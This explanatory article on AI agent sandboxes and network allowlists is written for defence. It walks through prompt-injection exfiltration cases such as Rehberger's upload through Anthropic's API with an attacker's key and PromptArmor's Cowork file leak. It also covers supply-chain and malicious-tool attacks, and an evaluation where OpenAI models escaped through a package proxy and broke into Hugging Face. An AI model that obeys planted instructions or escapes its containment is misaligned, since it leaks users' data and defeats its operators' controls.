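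- Amazon's code interpreter for agents left name lookups open while it restricted other outgoing traffic, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers showed how data could leave through them.
- Claude Code's check on trusted websites matched only part of the host name, a fault that OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) rates as high severity.

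Anthropic fixed the empty-list fault in November 2025. The company says it released the fix for the differing host names on 31 March 2026, but Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported that fault, says the fix came in a slightly later version. BeyondTrust (2026), the security company whose researchers found the open lookups, says Amazon has since closed that route.

Users may not learn that a fault had exposed them, even after it is fixed. Guan says teams affected by the empty-list fault couldn't know that their sandbox was effectively off. The vulnerability record named Anthropic's underlying software library, which many Claude Code users would not recognise. INCIBE gives the fault a severity score of only 1.8, so a firm that checked only serious warnings might have missed it.

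Other products can include the same library. GitLab's sandbox uses Anthropic's software and requires version 0.0.20 or later on custom images, which is later than the fix in version 0.0.16. GitLab's list also always contains its own default domains, so the standard configuration would not have produced an empty list.

Anthropic also received three reports of faults that let Claude Code run code before any sandboxed task began and before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code read a project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined in them before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic now delays this step until the user agrees.

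Anthropic has found established isolation tools dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself failed. Most of the faults above fit that pattern, because they arose in code that interpreted a list or a host name. They are too few to show how often such code fails, but a firm can test for similar faults by requesting an unlisted host, trying to look up a host name, and repeating both tests with an empty list.

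### Limits that remain when the check works

If a proxy checks host names correctly but doesn't decrypt traffic, a program may still be able to give it a permitted name while the encrypted request goes to another host. Docker says this problem is inherent in filtering encrypted traffic this way, so a patch to the name comparison would not remove it. Anthropic advises customers who need stronger protection to use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

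File limits can also leave a gap, because an agent can stay inside its permitted folder and still change a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later uses. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) reports several attacks that exploit this gap, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls a "trust handoff" flaw. The agent gains the extra access through the other program, even when the sandbox enforces its rules correctly.

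A decrypting proxy also cannot make a permitted destination safe. Anthropic warns that any setup that allows outgoing traffic can leak data the agent can read. A permitted service may also have security flaws. InfoQ describes an internal OpenAI evaluation in which an agent escaped through a vulnerable package proxy on the sandbox's allowlist. A patch can fix that flaw, but each service on a list may have others. The office agent's package mirror does much the same job as that proxy.

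## What can leave through an approved destination?

Data can leave through a permitted service even when that service has no security flaw. The service only has to accept data from anyone with an account, as many hosts on agents' allowlists do. The leak from Claude Cowork is a well-documented case, although Anthropic's full explanation came seven months after the first public report of the weakness.

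### How files left through Anthropic's own API

As of October 2025, Anthropic had recently started letting Claude's chat product make network requests from the sandbox where it runs code. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed requests to a short list of domains. Security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that the first entry on the list was Anthropic's own API.

Rehberger's report, *Claude Pirate* on Embrace The Red, describes the attack that later worked on Cowork. Planted instructions made Claude upload a user's data to the API with the attacker's key, so the data went to the attacker's account. Each upload could be up to 30 megabytes. In his demonstration, the data was the user's previous conversation, which Claude could look up through a new memory feature.

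The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then refused the instructions for a long time, partly because the visible key looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually disguised the instructions well enough that Claude followed them. The network check allowed every upload because each one went to a listed host.

Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, saying it concerned model safety. He disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, Anthropic told him after he published that such reports were in scope. He suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's documentation at the time advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

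In January 2026, Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview, and two days later PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that it had the same weakness. In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property files and added a document with hidden instructions. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's account without asking for approval. The attacker could then question Claude about the file, which contained financial figures and partial social security numbers.

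That demonstration used Claude Haiku. PromptArmor considers Claude Opus 4.5 more resistant to prompt injection, but in a separate test Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine in response.

Anthropic described its fix in May 2026. It didn't name the outside party who reported the leak, but the details match PromptArmor's account. The fix is a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, which is close to what Rehberger had proposed in October. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent, because Cowork's allowlist wouldn't cover a connection that starts at those servers.

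Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" and writes, "Every function reachable through any domain on an allowlist is now an attack surface." "Capability grant" fits only loosely because, unlike a capability, the allowlist entry for the API didn't state how the agent could use it.

The leak also differs from Hardy's confused deputy in who supplied the permission to write. At Tymshare, the user named the billing file and the compiler had permission to overwrite it. In the Cowork case, the attacker supplied permission to write to the receiving account, while the agent supplied the user's files and a route out. Tighter limits on the user's key would not have helped, because the upload didn't use that key.

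These accounts describe demonstrations rather than real thefts. A real theft could be hard to find afterwards. Anthropic points out that when planted instructions lead an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorized call.

### Hosts that anyone can join

Anthropic's API is a shared host, meaning one where strangers can open their own accounts or storage areas. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* gives several more examples. Anyone with a free account can publish a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software, so an attacker could trick an agent into publishing private data there. GitHub hosts public repositories and gists, which are short shared texts. Google's document host also serves online forms, and an attacker can create a form and collect whatever an agent submits to it.

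Preset lists often include shared hosts because agents need them for ordinary work. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Balanced" setting that permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts and common cloud services. OpenAI offers a preset called "Common dependencies" for the cloud version of Codex, its coding agent. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* warns that researchers have demonstrated ways to leak data through that preset, and that these still work. Codex's cloud agents normally have no internet access after setup, so the preset matters only if a user turns access on. In October 2025, Anthropic warned in its documentation that permitting a broad domain such as GitHub's could allow data exfiltration.

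PromptArmor recommends asking some questions before adding a domain:

- Can an outsider obtain an address under this domain and monitor what arrives there?
- Does the service accept data from anyone who supplies a valid key?
- Can someone submit data to a place on the service that an attacker controls?
- Does an untrusted party control the domain itself?

The office agent's model provider fails on the question about keys, as Anthropic's API did. The code host fails on the questions about keys and submissions, though the firm has partly dealt with keys because its software replaces any other key with the firm's own. The package mirror does best, provided it only serves packages and doesn't accept them.

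A domain entry can separate one customer of a service from another only if their addresses have different host names. Cloud storage companies may put the name of a customer's storage area in the host name or in the path. If it is in the path, all customers share one host name, and a domain check can't distinguish the firm's storage from an attacker's.

According to Anthropic's *Network requirements*, the sandbox in Claude Science, Anthropic's research application, always blocks storage addresses that name the customer's area in the path. Users and administrators can't remove this block, but they can permit a particular storage area if its name is part of the host name. The sandbox also blocks anonymous upload sites, paste sites and services that accept posted messages without an account, and users and administrators can't remove those blocks either.

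Anthropic's default list for Claude Code in the cloud is looser. It includes Google's shared storage address, although Claude Science blocks requests to that address when they name the storage area in the path. It also includes GitHub's gist site and an address where customers of Datadog, a monitoring company, send their logs. A coding agent may have good reasons to contact all of these, but judged by PromptArmor's questions, a stranger could use any of them to receive data.

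### Domain, method, path and account

A firm can make an entry narrower by specifying more than the domain. Each addition closes some routes and leaves others open:

| What the entry specifies | What it stops | What can still leave |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Requests to unlisted hosts | Data sent to any account or function on the host |
| Domain and read-type methods | Ordinary uploads and posts | Data written into the address of a page that an attacker can monitor |
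| Domain and path | Requests to another customer's area, if the path identifies it | Data sent to an account that only the key identifies |
| Domain and account | Requests that use an attacker's key | Anything the firm's own account can publish or share |

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how Codex users can restrict requests to the HTTP methods normally used for reading. This would stop an agent from uploading a file in the usual way, but the agent could still leak data by putting it in the address it requests. PromptArmor notes that Google Forms can receive an answer this way.

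To repair Cowork, Anthropic had to check whose account each request used, because that reliably distinguished legitimate requests from malicious ones. A method limit that blocked sending data would have disabled the product, since ordinary requests to the model also send data to the API. A path limit could have blocked file uploads and still allowed conversations with the model, but Rehberger had considered leaking data through conversations before finding that uploads worked better.

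Restricting the agent to the user's own account leaves a smaller problem, because that account may be able to share data with others. Suppose the office firm permits only its own part of the code host and only its own key. An agent that follows a planted instruction could still copy a customer list into one of the firm's public repositories, where anyone can read it. To prevent that, the firm would need a key that can't write to public repositories, or a separate check on what the agent publishes.

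These narrower rules also need upkeep, because each service has its own addresses and account system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* described a proxy between the agent and GitHub. Before sending code changes, the proxy verified a credential made for the session, confirmed that the changes were going only to the configured branch, and then attached the user's real token. Anthropic's current documentation instead tells users to set any branch limits in GitHub. A firm that relied on the earlier description might never have set them.

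An email to the user's own inbox can leak data to an outsider. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a case in which Microsoft's agent could email the user's inbox without approval and include images stored on outside websites. When the user opened such a message, the request for an image could give an attacker a link for downloading the user's files. In the terms used earlier, the agent had permission to email one mailbox, but its authority extended to any outside site from which that mailbox would load images.

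### Why a network block can work when judgement fails

Lists stop some leaks, and the exercise with the phished employee at Anthropic shows why a firm would want one. The exercise repeated one prompt 25 times, and the credentials went out in 24 of those tries. This shows how reliably that prompt worked but doesn't give a success rate for phishing in general.

Even a perfect judge of the employee's intentions would have approved the request, because the employee wanted Claude to carry it out. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A network rule would still have blocked the request, because a reasonable list would not have included the researcher's outside address.

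However, this block can fail if the user is able to approve new domains. Claude Code's local sandbox normally asks the user before it contacts a new domain, and an employee who believed the colleague's email might well have approved the address. According to Anthropic, an organisation can prevent this by locking the list, so that the software blocks unlisted domains without asking.

Anthropic argues from the design of these controls and doesn't report repeating the exercise with a network block in place. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared attacks with and without a block.

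### What *Silent Egress* measured

The researchers, who work at eBay, built a test agent on Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. In each run, a user asked the agent to summarize a web page. The agent's software automatically fetched the page and placed its text in the model's context, next to a made-up secret. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled, and they counted the requests it received.

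In each run, the instructions were in one of four places on the page: the title, description, main text or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, which automatically forward a request from one address to another. The instructions were to provide the secret either in one piece or in four. The main experiment had 480 runs, 30 for each of the 16 combinations.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the attack runs, or 88%. It never did so in 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer looked normal, so a user or filter that checked only the answer would not have detected the attack.

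Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. The results work out to 238 successes in 240 runs when the instructions asked for one piece, and 185 in 240 when they asked for four. An attacker might accept the lower success rate to get past some filters that look for a complete secret in a single request. Splitting the data makes no difference to a check on destinations. The finer measurements of split secrets need some caution, because Lan and colleagues report that sensitive data appeared somewhere in the first three requests less often than in the first request alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

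They then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, with instructions in the main text and the secret in one piece. Each row covers 30 runs:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the model's standing instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
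| Warning and labels together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |
| All of these together | 0% | 0% |

Despite a warning never to follow instructions from web content, the model followed them in two thirds of the runs. Labelling the content made no difference by itself. With an allowlist of four domains, the model still tried to send the secret in all 30 runs, but the software blocked it every time.

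Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly outside the list, so the zero result mainly confirms that the check ran and that the agent had no other way out. The figures for the warning and the labels are more informative, since nobody could have worked them out in advance.

The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. These filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell to 7 in 30 with the word filter and to none with the filter for random-looking text. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes changed the form of the secret, so that the word filter didn't recognise it. In that case the other 23 requests should have reached the server, but none did. The allowlist result is easier to interpret because the software blocked exactly as many requests as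 the model made.

It is unclear how far the figures apply to other agents. Lan and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because they used simple attacks, but they also say that the set-up favoured the attacker, since the model had minimal instructions and the secret was in plain view. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The low attack success rates that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.7 suggest that training can outweigh this effect, but the two tests are too different to compare directly.

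The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to current commercial agents. The difference between the two kinds of defence should be more likely to hold for them, because a correctly enforced network rule has the same effect on a request whichever model wrote it.

Lan and colleagues also describe ways around an allowlist, including permitted sites that have been hacked or that redirect visitors elsewhere. A proxy that checks every connection can block a redirect to an unlisted host, because following the redirect requires a new connection. But data can still go to an attacker's account on a listed host. If the planted instructions had named such an account, the domain check would have let all 30 requests through.

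## What do permitted sources bring with them?

The pages, packages and tool results that an approved host returns may contain planted instructions or harmful code, even when the host itself works properly. A domain check controls whether the office agent may contact the code host, but it doesn't cover the content that the host returns.

### An audited connector can load unaudited data

Companies often review a connector before they let an agent use it, but Anthropic writes that an "audited connector isn't the same as audited data." In its example, a GitHub connector passes its malware checks and then loads a poisoned README, the introductory file of a repository, straight into the model's context.

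The audit covers the connector's code, which stays the same until somebody updates it, but not the data the connector fetches, which differs between repositories and may have many authors. Suppose the billing program's repository is public, so customers can file bug reports there. When the office agent looks up the open bugs, it reads whatever strangers have written. A rule that permits only the firm's own repository would not keep this text out, because the bug reports are in that repository. Neither would a fixed lookup table if one of its entries fetches the list of bugs.

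Files on the user's own computer can have the same problem. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news digest, describes an instruction file that the security company Forever Security documented in October. The file was in a Downloads folder and contained instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package. An agent with permission to read that folder could read the file like any other.

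Planted text can also remain after the connection that delivered it has closed. Anthropic warns that instructions saved in an agent's memory or in a shared folder load again each time the agent starts. If the firm removed a host from its list after an attack, it would still have to search for anything the agent had saved from that host.

### One entry can admit a whole registry

A package registry is a particularly broad entry on an allowlist because anyone may publish there. Harbor is a framework for running agents on test tasks, and its *Network Policy* gives a sample allowlist with only two hosts: OpenAI's API and PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The PyPI entry covers every package on the registry, including packages published after the developer writes the list.

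Let C(x, t) be everything that resource x serves at time t. At time t, an agent with the list L may receive anything in the union of C(x, t) over all x in L. Freezing L fixes which resources are on the list, but what they serve can still change. The office firm's mirror fetches any library it lacks from the public registry, so its contents effectively include the whole registry.

GitLab says its sandbox is designed to help prevent agents from loading malicious code from external sources. A domain list can block such code from unlisted sites, but it will let through a malicious package from a listed registry.

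Coding agents are software that people install from registries. On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline CLI, an open-source coding agent, on npm. According to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), the altered version also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. People and automated systems downloaded the altered version roughly 4,000 times in the eight hours or so that it was available.

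The harm seems to have been small. Cline found no other changes, and a researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation didn't start its background service. The download figure mainly shows how far an altered release can spread in a working day. Whoever published the release could have included something worse, and an allowlist containing npm would still have permitted the download.

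Before this release, security researcher Adnan Khan had found that Cline's own use of an agent could expose its publishing credentials. Cline's repository automatically ran Claude on every new issue, with excessive permissions, so a stranger could give Claude instructions by writing them in an issue. Text from one approved source could therefore have led to malicious code in another, the registry.

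An agent may also help choose a malicious package. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes a package that stole secrets and gave attackers access to funds. A change that Claude Opus reportedly co-authored added the package to an autonomous trading agent's code in February 2026. Co-authorship does not establish whether the model or a person picked the package.

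The security company ReversingLabs linked the package to a campaign of more than 60 packages and over 300 versions in seven months. The attackers attracted developers with useful-looking packages and put the malware in those packages' dependencies (the other packages they need). A firm that checked only the packages it had chosen could therefore miss the malware.

### Why approval can expire

Anthropic distinguishes local tools from remote ones. With a local tool, the firm can read the code and pin the version, which means accepting only one exact version. The software can enforce this by computing a hash, a short value derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the value recorded at approval. If anyone has altered the file, the values will almost certainly differ.

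A remote tool, such as a hosted MCP server, runs on someone else's computer. The firm receives only the tool's answers, so it has no file to compare. The operator can change the program at any time without changing its address on the allowlist.

A local tool can change too if the firm accepts updates automatically. One npm tool for Codex users worked as advertised for about a month and attracted more than 29,000 weekly downloads. An update then added code that stole users' login tokens, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads linked to malicious npm supply*. The malicious code never appeared in the source on GitHub, so the firm would have had to inspect the package that npm delivered to find it.

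A trusted product's name does not guarantee that a copy is safe either. On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's own channels were unaffected. The tampered copy collected information about the user's computer and tried to open a tunnel that could let an outsider in (Arghire, 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack*).

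Pinning also keeps only the code in the pinned copy from changing. In May 2026, attackers released an altered version of Nx Console, an editor extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026) reports that the altered version fetched its harmful code after installation, from the project's official GitHub repository. That code searched for several kinds of secrets, including those in Claude Code settings. Pinning the altered version would not have kept the fetched code from changing, and a domain list that permitted GitHub would have allowed the download.

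Some packages add tools to the agent. The security company Socket traced one malware campaign to at least 19 npm packages. The malware added a hidden MCP server to the settings of several AI assistants. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools*, the server contained instructions for the assistant to quietly collect passwords and keys. If a firm had approved only the npm registry, an agent that installed one of these packages would still have gained a tool that nobody had reviewed.

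### How one tool can exploit another

A malicious tool can do harm without exceeding its own permissions, because the agent may pass it data from other tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examines this in LangChain and Llama-Index, two frameworks for building agents.

The attack works because a model chooses tools by their names, descriptions and arguments, without seeing their code. An attacker can therefore describe a malicious tool as a helper for a popular one. For example, LangChain's YouTube search tool takes keywords and a number in a particular format. A malicious tool described as preparing this input will receive the user's query just before the search runs. It can send the query to the attacker, or change the keywords so that the user gets misleading results.

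The model may call such a helper even when it doesn't need one. In another test, a financial news tool required a company's stock symbol. The models could have supplied the symbols without help, but they still used a helper described as a way to look them up.

To measure how many tools were open to this attack, Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord. For each target, it generated malicious companion tools, gave a test agent a suitable task, and checked whether the agent called the companion and whether the companion could then steal or alter data. Chord tested 66 real tools:

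| Result | Share of the tools tested |
|---|---|
| The companion inserted itself into the task | At least 75% |
| It also collected data from the target or other tools | About 54% |
| It also corrupted data | About 51% |

Li and colleagues report the last two results as 72% and 68% of the tools in the first row, and the shares shown here are calculated from those percentages.

These percentages count tools that a malicious companion could exploit, not tools that were themselves malicious or agents that were compromised. The attack works only if a developer has already added the companion to the agent's tools, and the study didn't measure how often that happens. The models named in the study, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind current ones. Still, the finding shows that reviewing each tool separately can miss a problem that appears only when two of them work together.

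Li and colleagues also tested several earlier defences, including filters that remove unnecessary tools and limits on the data passed to each tool, and found them ineffective against the attacks. A filter has trouble catching a companion that seems necessary for the task. Limits on data have a similar weakness, since a helper that prepares search queries appears to need them.

One of their attacks combined this problem with a change after approval. A tool that offered to tidy up locations had a harmless description, and agents usually ignored it when they searched for restaurants. When the tool started, however, it replaced that description with text from a remote server, which included an instruction to always use the tool before the restaurant search, and agents then did so. A developer who had read only the original description would have approved the tool without seeing that instruction.

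LangChain's documentation also recommends importing whole sets of related tools so that the agent can choose the most suitable one. One approval then covers several tools, including some the task may not need. If the set loads its tool descriptions from a server, the developer may not know exactly what the agent will see.

### Services with more access than the agent

Some permitted services, like the office agent's mirror and its provider's web search, can contact hosts that the agent can't. The agent's own proxy can monitor the connection to the service but not the connections the service then makes.

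Search results can include content from unlisted websites, so an instruction planted on one of those sites can reach the agent even though the agent never sent the site a request.

The mirror and the search service are meant to make these connections, but a service can also have a flaw that lets a client choose where it connects. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, built a test web application with a tool-using model and tried to make its server send requests on an attacker's behalf. Across the seven models and five scenarios they tested, susceptibility varied substantially between models. They conclude that the weakness comes from the application's design, though the model strongly affects how often an attack succeeds. Replacing the model could therefore reduce successful attacks, but the server would keep the same network access.

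In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped through a vulnerable package proxy during an evaluation and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* that the only network access allowed was installing packages through that proxy, so even a list with a single entry did not contain the models.

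Package services had such flaws before agents used them. InfoQ points out that an ordinary build system mostly follows a fixed sequence of steps, while an agent can decide what to try next when a step fails. An agent is therefore more likely to find an unintended route through a service that had caused no trouble for years.

### What the remedies cost

Several measures limit what an approved source can bring in, but each one also makes the agent slower, less useful or harder to maintain:

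| Remedy | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen mirror | Harmful packages already in the mirror | Somebody must add new libraries and security fixes |
| Pinned versions | A harmful version that someone pinned, or code it fetches later | Somebody must review and approve updates |
| Narrow onward access for services | Harm through the hosts a service still needs | Requests fail when a service needs an unlisted host |
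| Inspection of returned content | Instructions that the inspector misses | Delay on each result |

A frozen mirror serves only the packages that the firm has copied into it. A less strict version accepts new releases after a delay. The altered releases were available for about eight hours (Cline), 11 hours (Claude Code) and 11 minutes (Nx Console), so a firm that waited 24 hours before accepting any update would have avoided all three. Security fixes would also arrive a day late unless somebody made an exception. The delay helps only if other people find the problem in time, and it would probably be less effective against attackers who keep publishing new packages for seven months.

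Another option is to install everything first and remove the registry from the list before the agent starts. Harbor allows this because its network limits for the agent don't apply during set-up. However, the agent then can't add a library halfway through a task, and removing the registry doesn't prevent harm during installation, which is when the altered Cline package installed OpenClaw.

For pinning to work well, the firm has to pin dependencies along with the packages it chose. It may also check signed records of where and how a package was built. The Endor Labs researcher advised users to notice when such a record suddenly disappears. However, the Nx Console malware could use stolen publishing credentials to create valid signed records for malicious packages, so a valid signature doesn't prove that a package is safe.

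Narrowing what an agent can reach through a permitted service requires changing that service. The office firm can make its own mirror serve only libraries the mirror already has, but for the code host and the model provider it can only use the settings their operators offer. InfoQ also recommends that sensitive services authenticate each client separately, rather than accept a request just because it came from a trusted network. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI announced stricter network restrictions and more isolated test environments after the July incident.

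Anthropic notes that pinning, signatures and code review address harmful code but miss prompt injection. They would not catch an instruction planted in an ordinary bug report. In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can inspect a tool's results, using a small, fast model, before the results enter the main model's context. Anthropic favours this check even though it adds delay and isn't a perfect defence.

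Inspection also misses what a remote tool does with the data it receives, because it examines only what the tool returns. A tool that formats search queries could copy each one to an attacker and still return it correctly formatted. Anthropic advises firms to try unreviewed remote tools on fake data first. This limits the damage during the trial, but the operator can change the tool after the firm starts giving it real data.

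## How much can leak through choices from a fixed table?

A tool that secretly copies search queries captures whatever the agent writes in them. If the agent can only pick numbered entries from a table that a developer wrote in advance, it can't write stolen data into a query. Someone who sees which entries it picks can still learn something, but the size of the table and the number of picks limit how much.

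### An agent that writes nothing

The action-selector pattern described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues is the strictest version of this design. Since the model never reads what an action fetches, instructions planted in that material can't influence it. Malicious instructions can still arrive in the user's message, for example when the user pastes in text from an attacker's website.

The pattern gives up much of what makes a language model useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that finds and sorts files on a user's computer. If developers hard-code its commands, they have to do most of the work in advance, and the assistant mostly loses its ability to handle vague searches. Another of their examples is a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each message with a list of approved requests and acts only if one is similar enough, so it refuses reasonable requests that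 nobody anticipated. An attacker might word a message so that it matches the wrong entry, but presumably every request on the list is safe to run.

The office agent has to use the release notes, so a less strict design could have a second model, with no tools, read them and return only "yes" or "no". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use this method to find invoices among a user's files. A planted instruction could make the second model give the wrong answer, but it couldn't send the main agent anything else. The method works only when developers can break a task into yes-or-no questions.

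Many agents need to read more than yes-or-no answers. An agent that reads whole pages may come across both a secret and an instruction to leak it. If it can act only through a fixed table, the remaining question is how much its choices can reveal.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The computer scientist Butler Lampson studied a similar question in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program passed none of it to anyone else.

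The program might save the data in a file that its owner can read, or hide information in an output that the owner is supposed to receive, such as the bill. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for a route not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on a shared computer's load.

An agent's choice from a table is more like the bill, since the agent has to send it to do its job. The timing of the choice is closer to a covert channel. Lampson proposed that the customer should determine everything the program puts into both kinds of channel. If a firm determined all of an agent's choices, the agent would be pointless, so the firm has to accept some leakage and try to keep it small.

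### Counting the possible choices

Suppose a table has N entries and the agent makes k choices, one after another. It has N options each time, which gives N^k possible sequences. One bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities, and log2 M bits are enough to distinguish M. Someone who sees every choice in order therefore learns at most

log2(N^k) = k log2 N bits.

This holds whatever scheme the attacker designs, because the observer can't distinguish more cases than there are sequences. The number of sequences also limits how much they can help an attacker guess a secret. If the attacker's best guess is right with probability p, then seeing one of M possible sequences raises that probability to at most Mp on average.

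Each choice from a table of 4,096 entries carries up to 12 bits, since 4,096 is 2^12. Ten choices carry at most 120 bits, so the agent needs at least 11 to reveal a complete 128-bit key. However, a limit of ten choices would not keep the key safe, because the missing 8 bits leave only 256 possible keys, and an attacker who can test guesses could try them all. Even after nine choices, only about a million possible keys would remain.

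The bound depends on what the observer can distinguish. If the observer sees the order of the choices, two choices from a table of 64 entries have 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible outcomes, or 12 bits. If the observer sees which entries the agent chose but not their order, there are 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 outcomes, including those where it chose the same entry twice. That is about 11.02 bits, so hiding the order lowers the bound by slightly less than one bit. The reduction is larger for longer sequences, and for 11 choices from 4,096 entries the bound falls from 132 bits to about 107.

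An attacker on the internet usually sees only requests to pages they control. If they monitor three of the 4,096 entries, they can distinguish at most four outcomes per choice: a request to one of the three pages, or to none of them. Each choice can then leak at most 2 bits to them, so leaking a 128-bit key would take at least 64 choices.

If the agent can also choose among T delays that the observer can tell apart, each choice has NT outcomes and the bound rises to k log2(NT). With 4,096 entries and 16 such delays, each choice could carry 16 bits, and eight choices would be enough for the key. The firm could prevent leaks through timing by having its software send requests at fixed times.

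### Why a key is easier to leak than a document

The minimum number of choices is very different for a short secret and a long file. These figures assume that the observer sees every choice in order but learns nothing from timing, and that nobody has compressed the document:

| Entries the observer can tell apart | Bits per choice | Choices for a 128-bit key | Choices for a one-megabyte document |
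|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 128 | 8,000,000 |
| 64 | 6 | 22 | 1,333,334 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 11 | 666,667 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 7 | 400,000 |

The attack that Rehberger demonstrated on Claude could upload 30 megabytes in one request. Sending that much by choosing entries from a 4,096-entry table would take at least 20 million choices. A fixed table therefore protects well against the theft of large files.

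It protects keys much less well. A 128-bit key is only 16 bytes, but it may open a whole database, and the attacker could then copy the data without using the agent. This is another reason to keep keys out of the model's conversation.

A file's size is a poor guide to how much harm leaking a few bits of it could do, because documents can also contain short secrets. One bit is enough to reveal whether the office firm plans to sell itself, and 12 bits are enough to identify which of its 4,096 customers is about to sue it.

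### Fewer entries or fewer choices

Limiting the number of choices usually helps more than shortening the table. Halving the number of choices halves the bound, while halving the table saves only one bit per choice. To halve the bound by shortening a 4,096-entry table, the firm would have to cut it to 64 entries.

The limit has to cover the whole time the agent has access to the secret. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* lets developers cap the number of pages Claude fetches, but the cap applies to each request the developer's application makes, and there is no default cap. If the developer allows five fetches per request and an attacker can distinguish 4,096 pages, one request could leak up to 60 bits and three could leak up to 180, which is more than enough for the key.

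Another option is to stop the agent from visiting the same page twice in a session. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger suggests either this or storing each response for a few minutes so that a repeat visit doesn't reach the website.

If an agent can visit each of 64 pages only once, it can leak at most about 297 bits to an attacker who sees the order of visits, however long the session lasts. If the attacker sees only which pages the agent visited, there are 2^64 possible sets, so the limit is 64 bits. Only the second limit is below the length of a 128-bit key. Rehberger points out that requests may arrive out of order, which would help the defender, though a firm shouldn't count on it.

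### How OpenAI and Anthropic restrict links

OpenAI uses something like a very large table to decide which links its agents may open automatically. This safeguard is meant to stop leaks through web addresses that contain private data (OpenAI, *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026).

OpenAI considers a list of trusted domains insufficient, partly because of redirects and partly because strict lists produce too many warnings. Instead, it checks whether its own crawler, a program that collects public web pages, has already recorded the exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has recorded is much less likely to contain a particular user's data. If the crawler has recorded the address, the agent may open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to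 open the address.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says the same mechanism applies to navigation in its Atlas browser and to searches and navigation in Deep Research, its tool for longer research tasks.

The check stops the agent from writing a secret into a new address, but its choice among recorded addresses can still leak information. Rehberger reports that OpenAI acknowledges this in its technical paper. N in the formula depends on how many pages the attacker has in the index, and owners of larger websites may already have enough for a useful leak. An attacker could also publish more pages for the crawler to find, though doubling the number of indexed pages adds only about one bit per visit.

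Rehberger still considers the check a significant improvement, but he worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about it and may leave it out of new features, as he says happened earlier with the ChatGPT apps for macOS and iOS. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks of user data through the address, not that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

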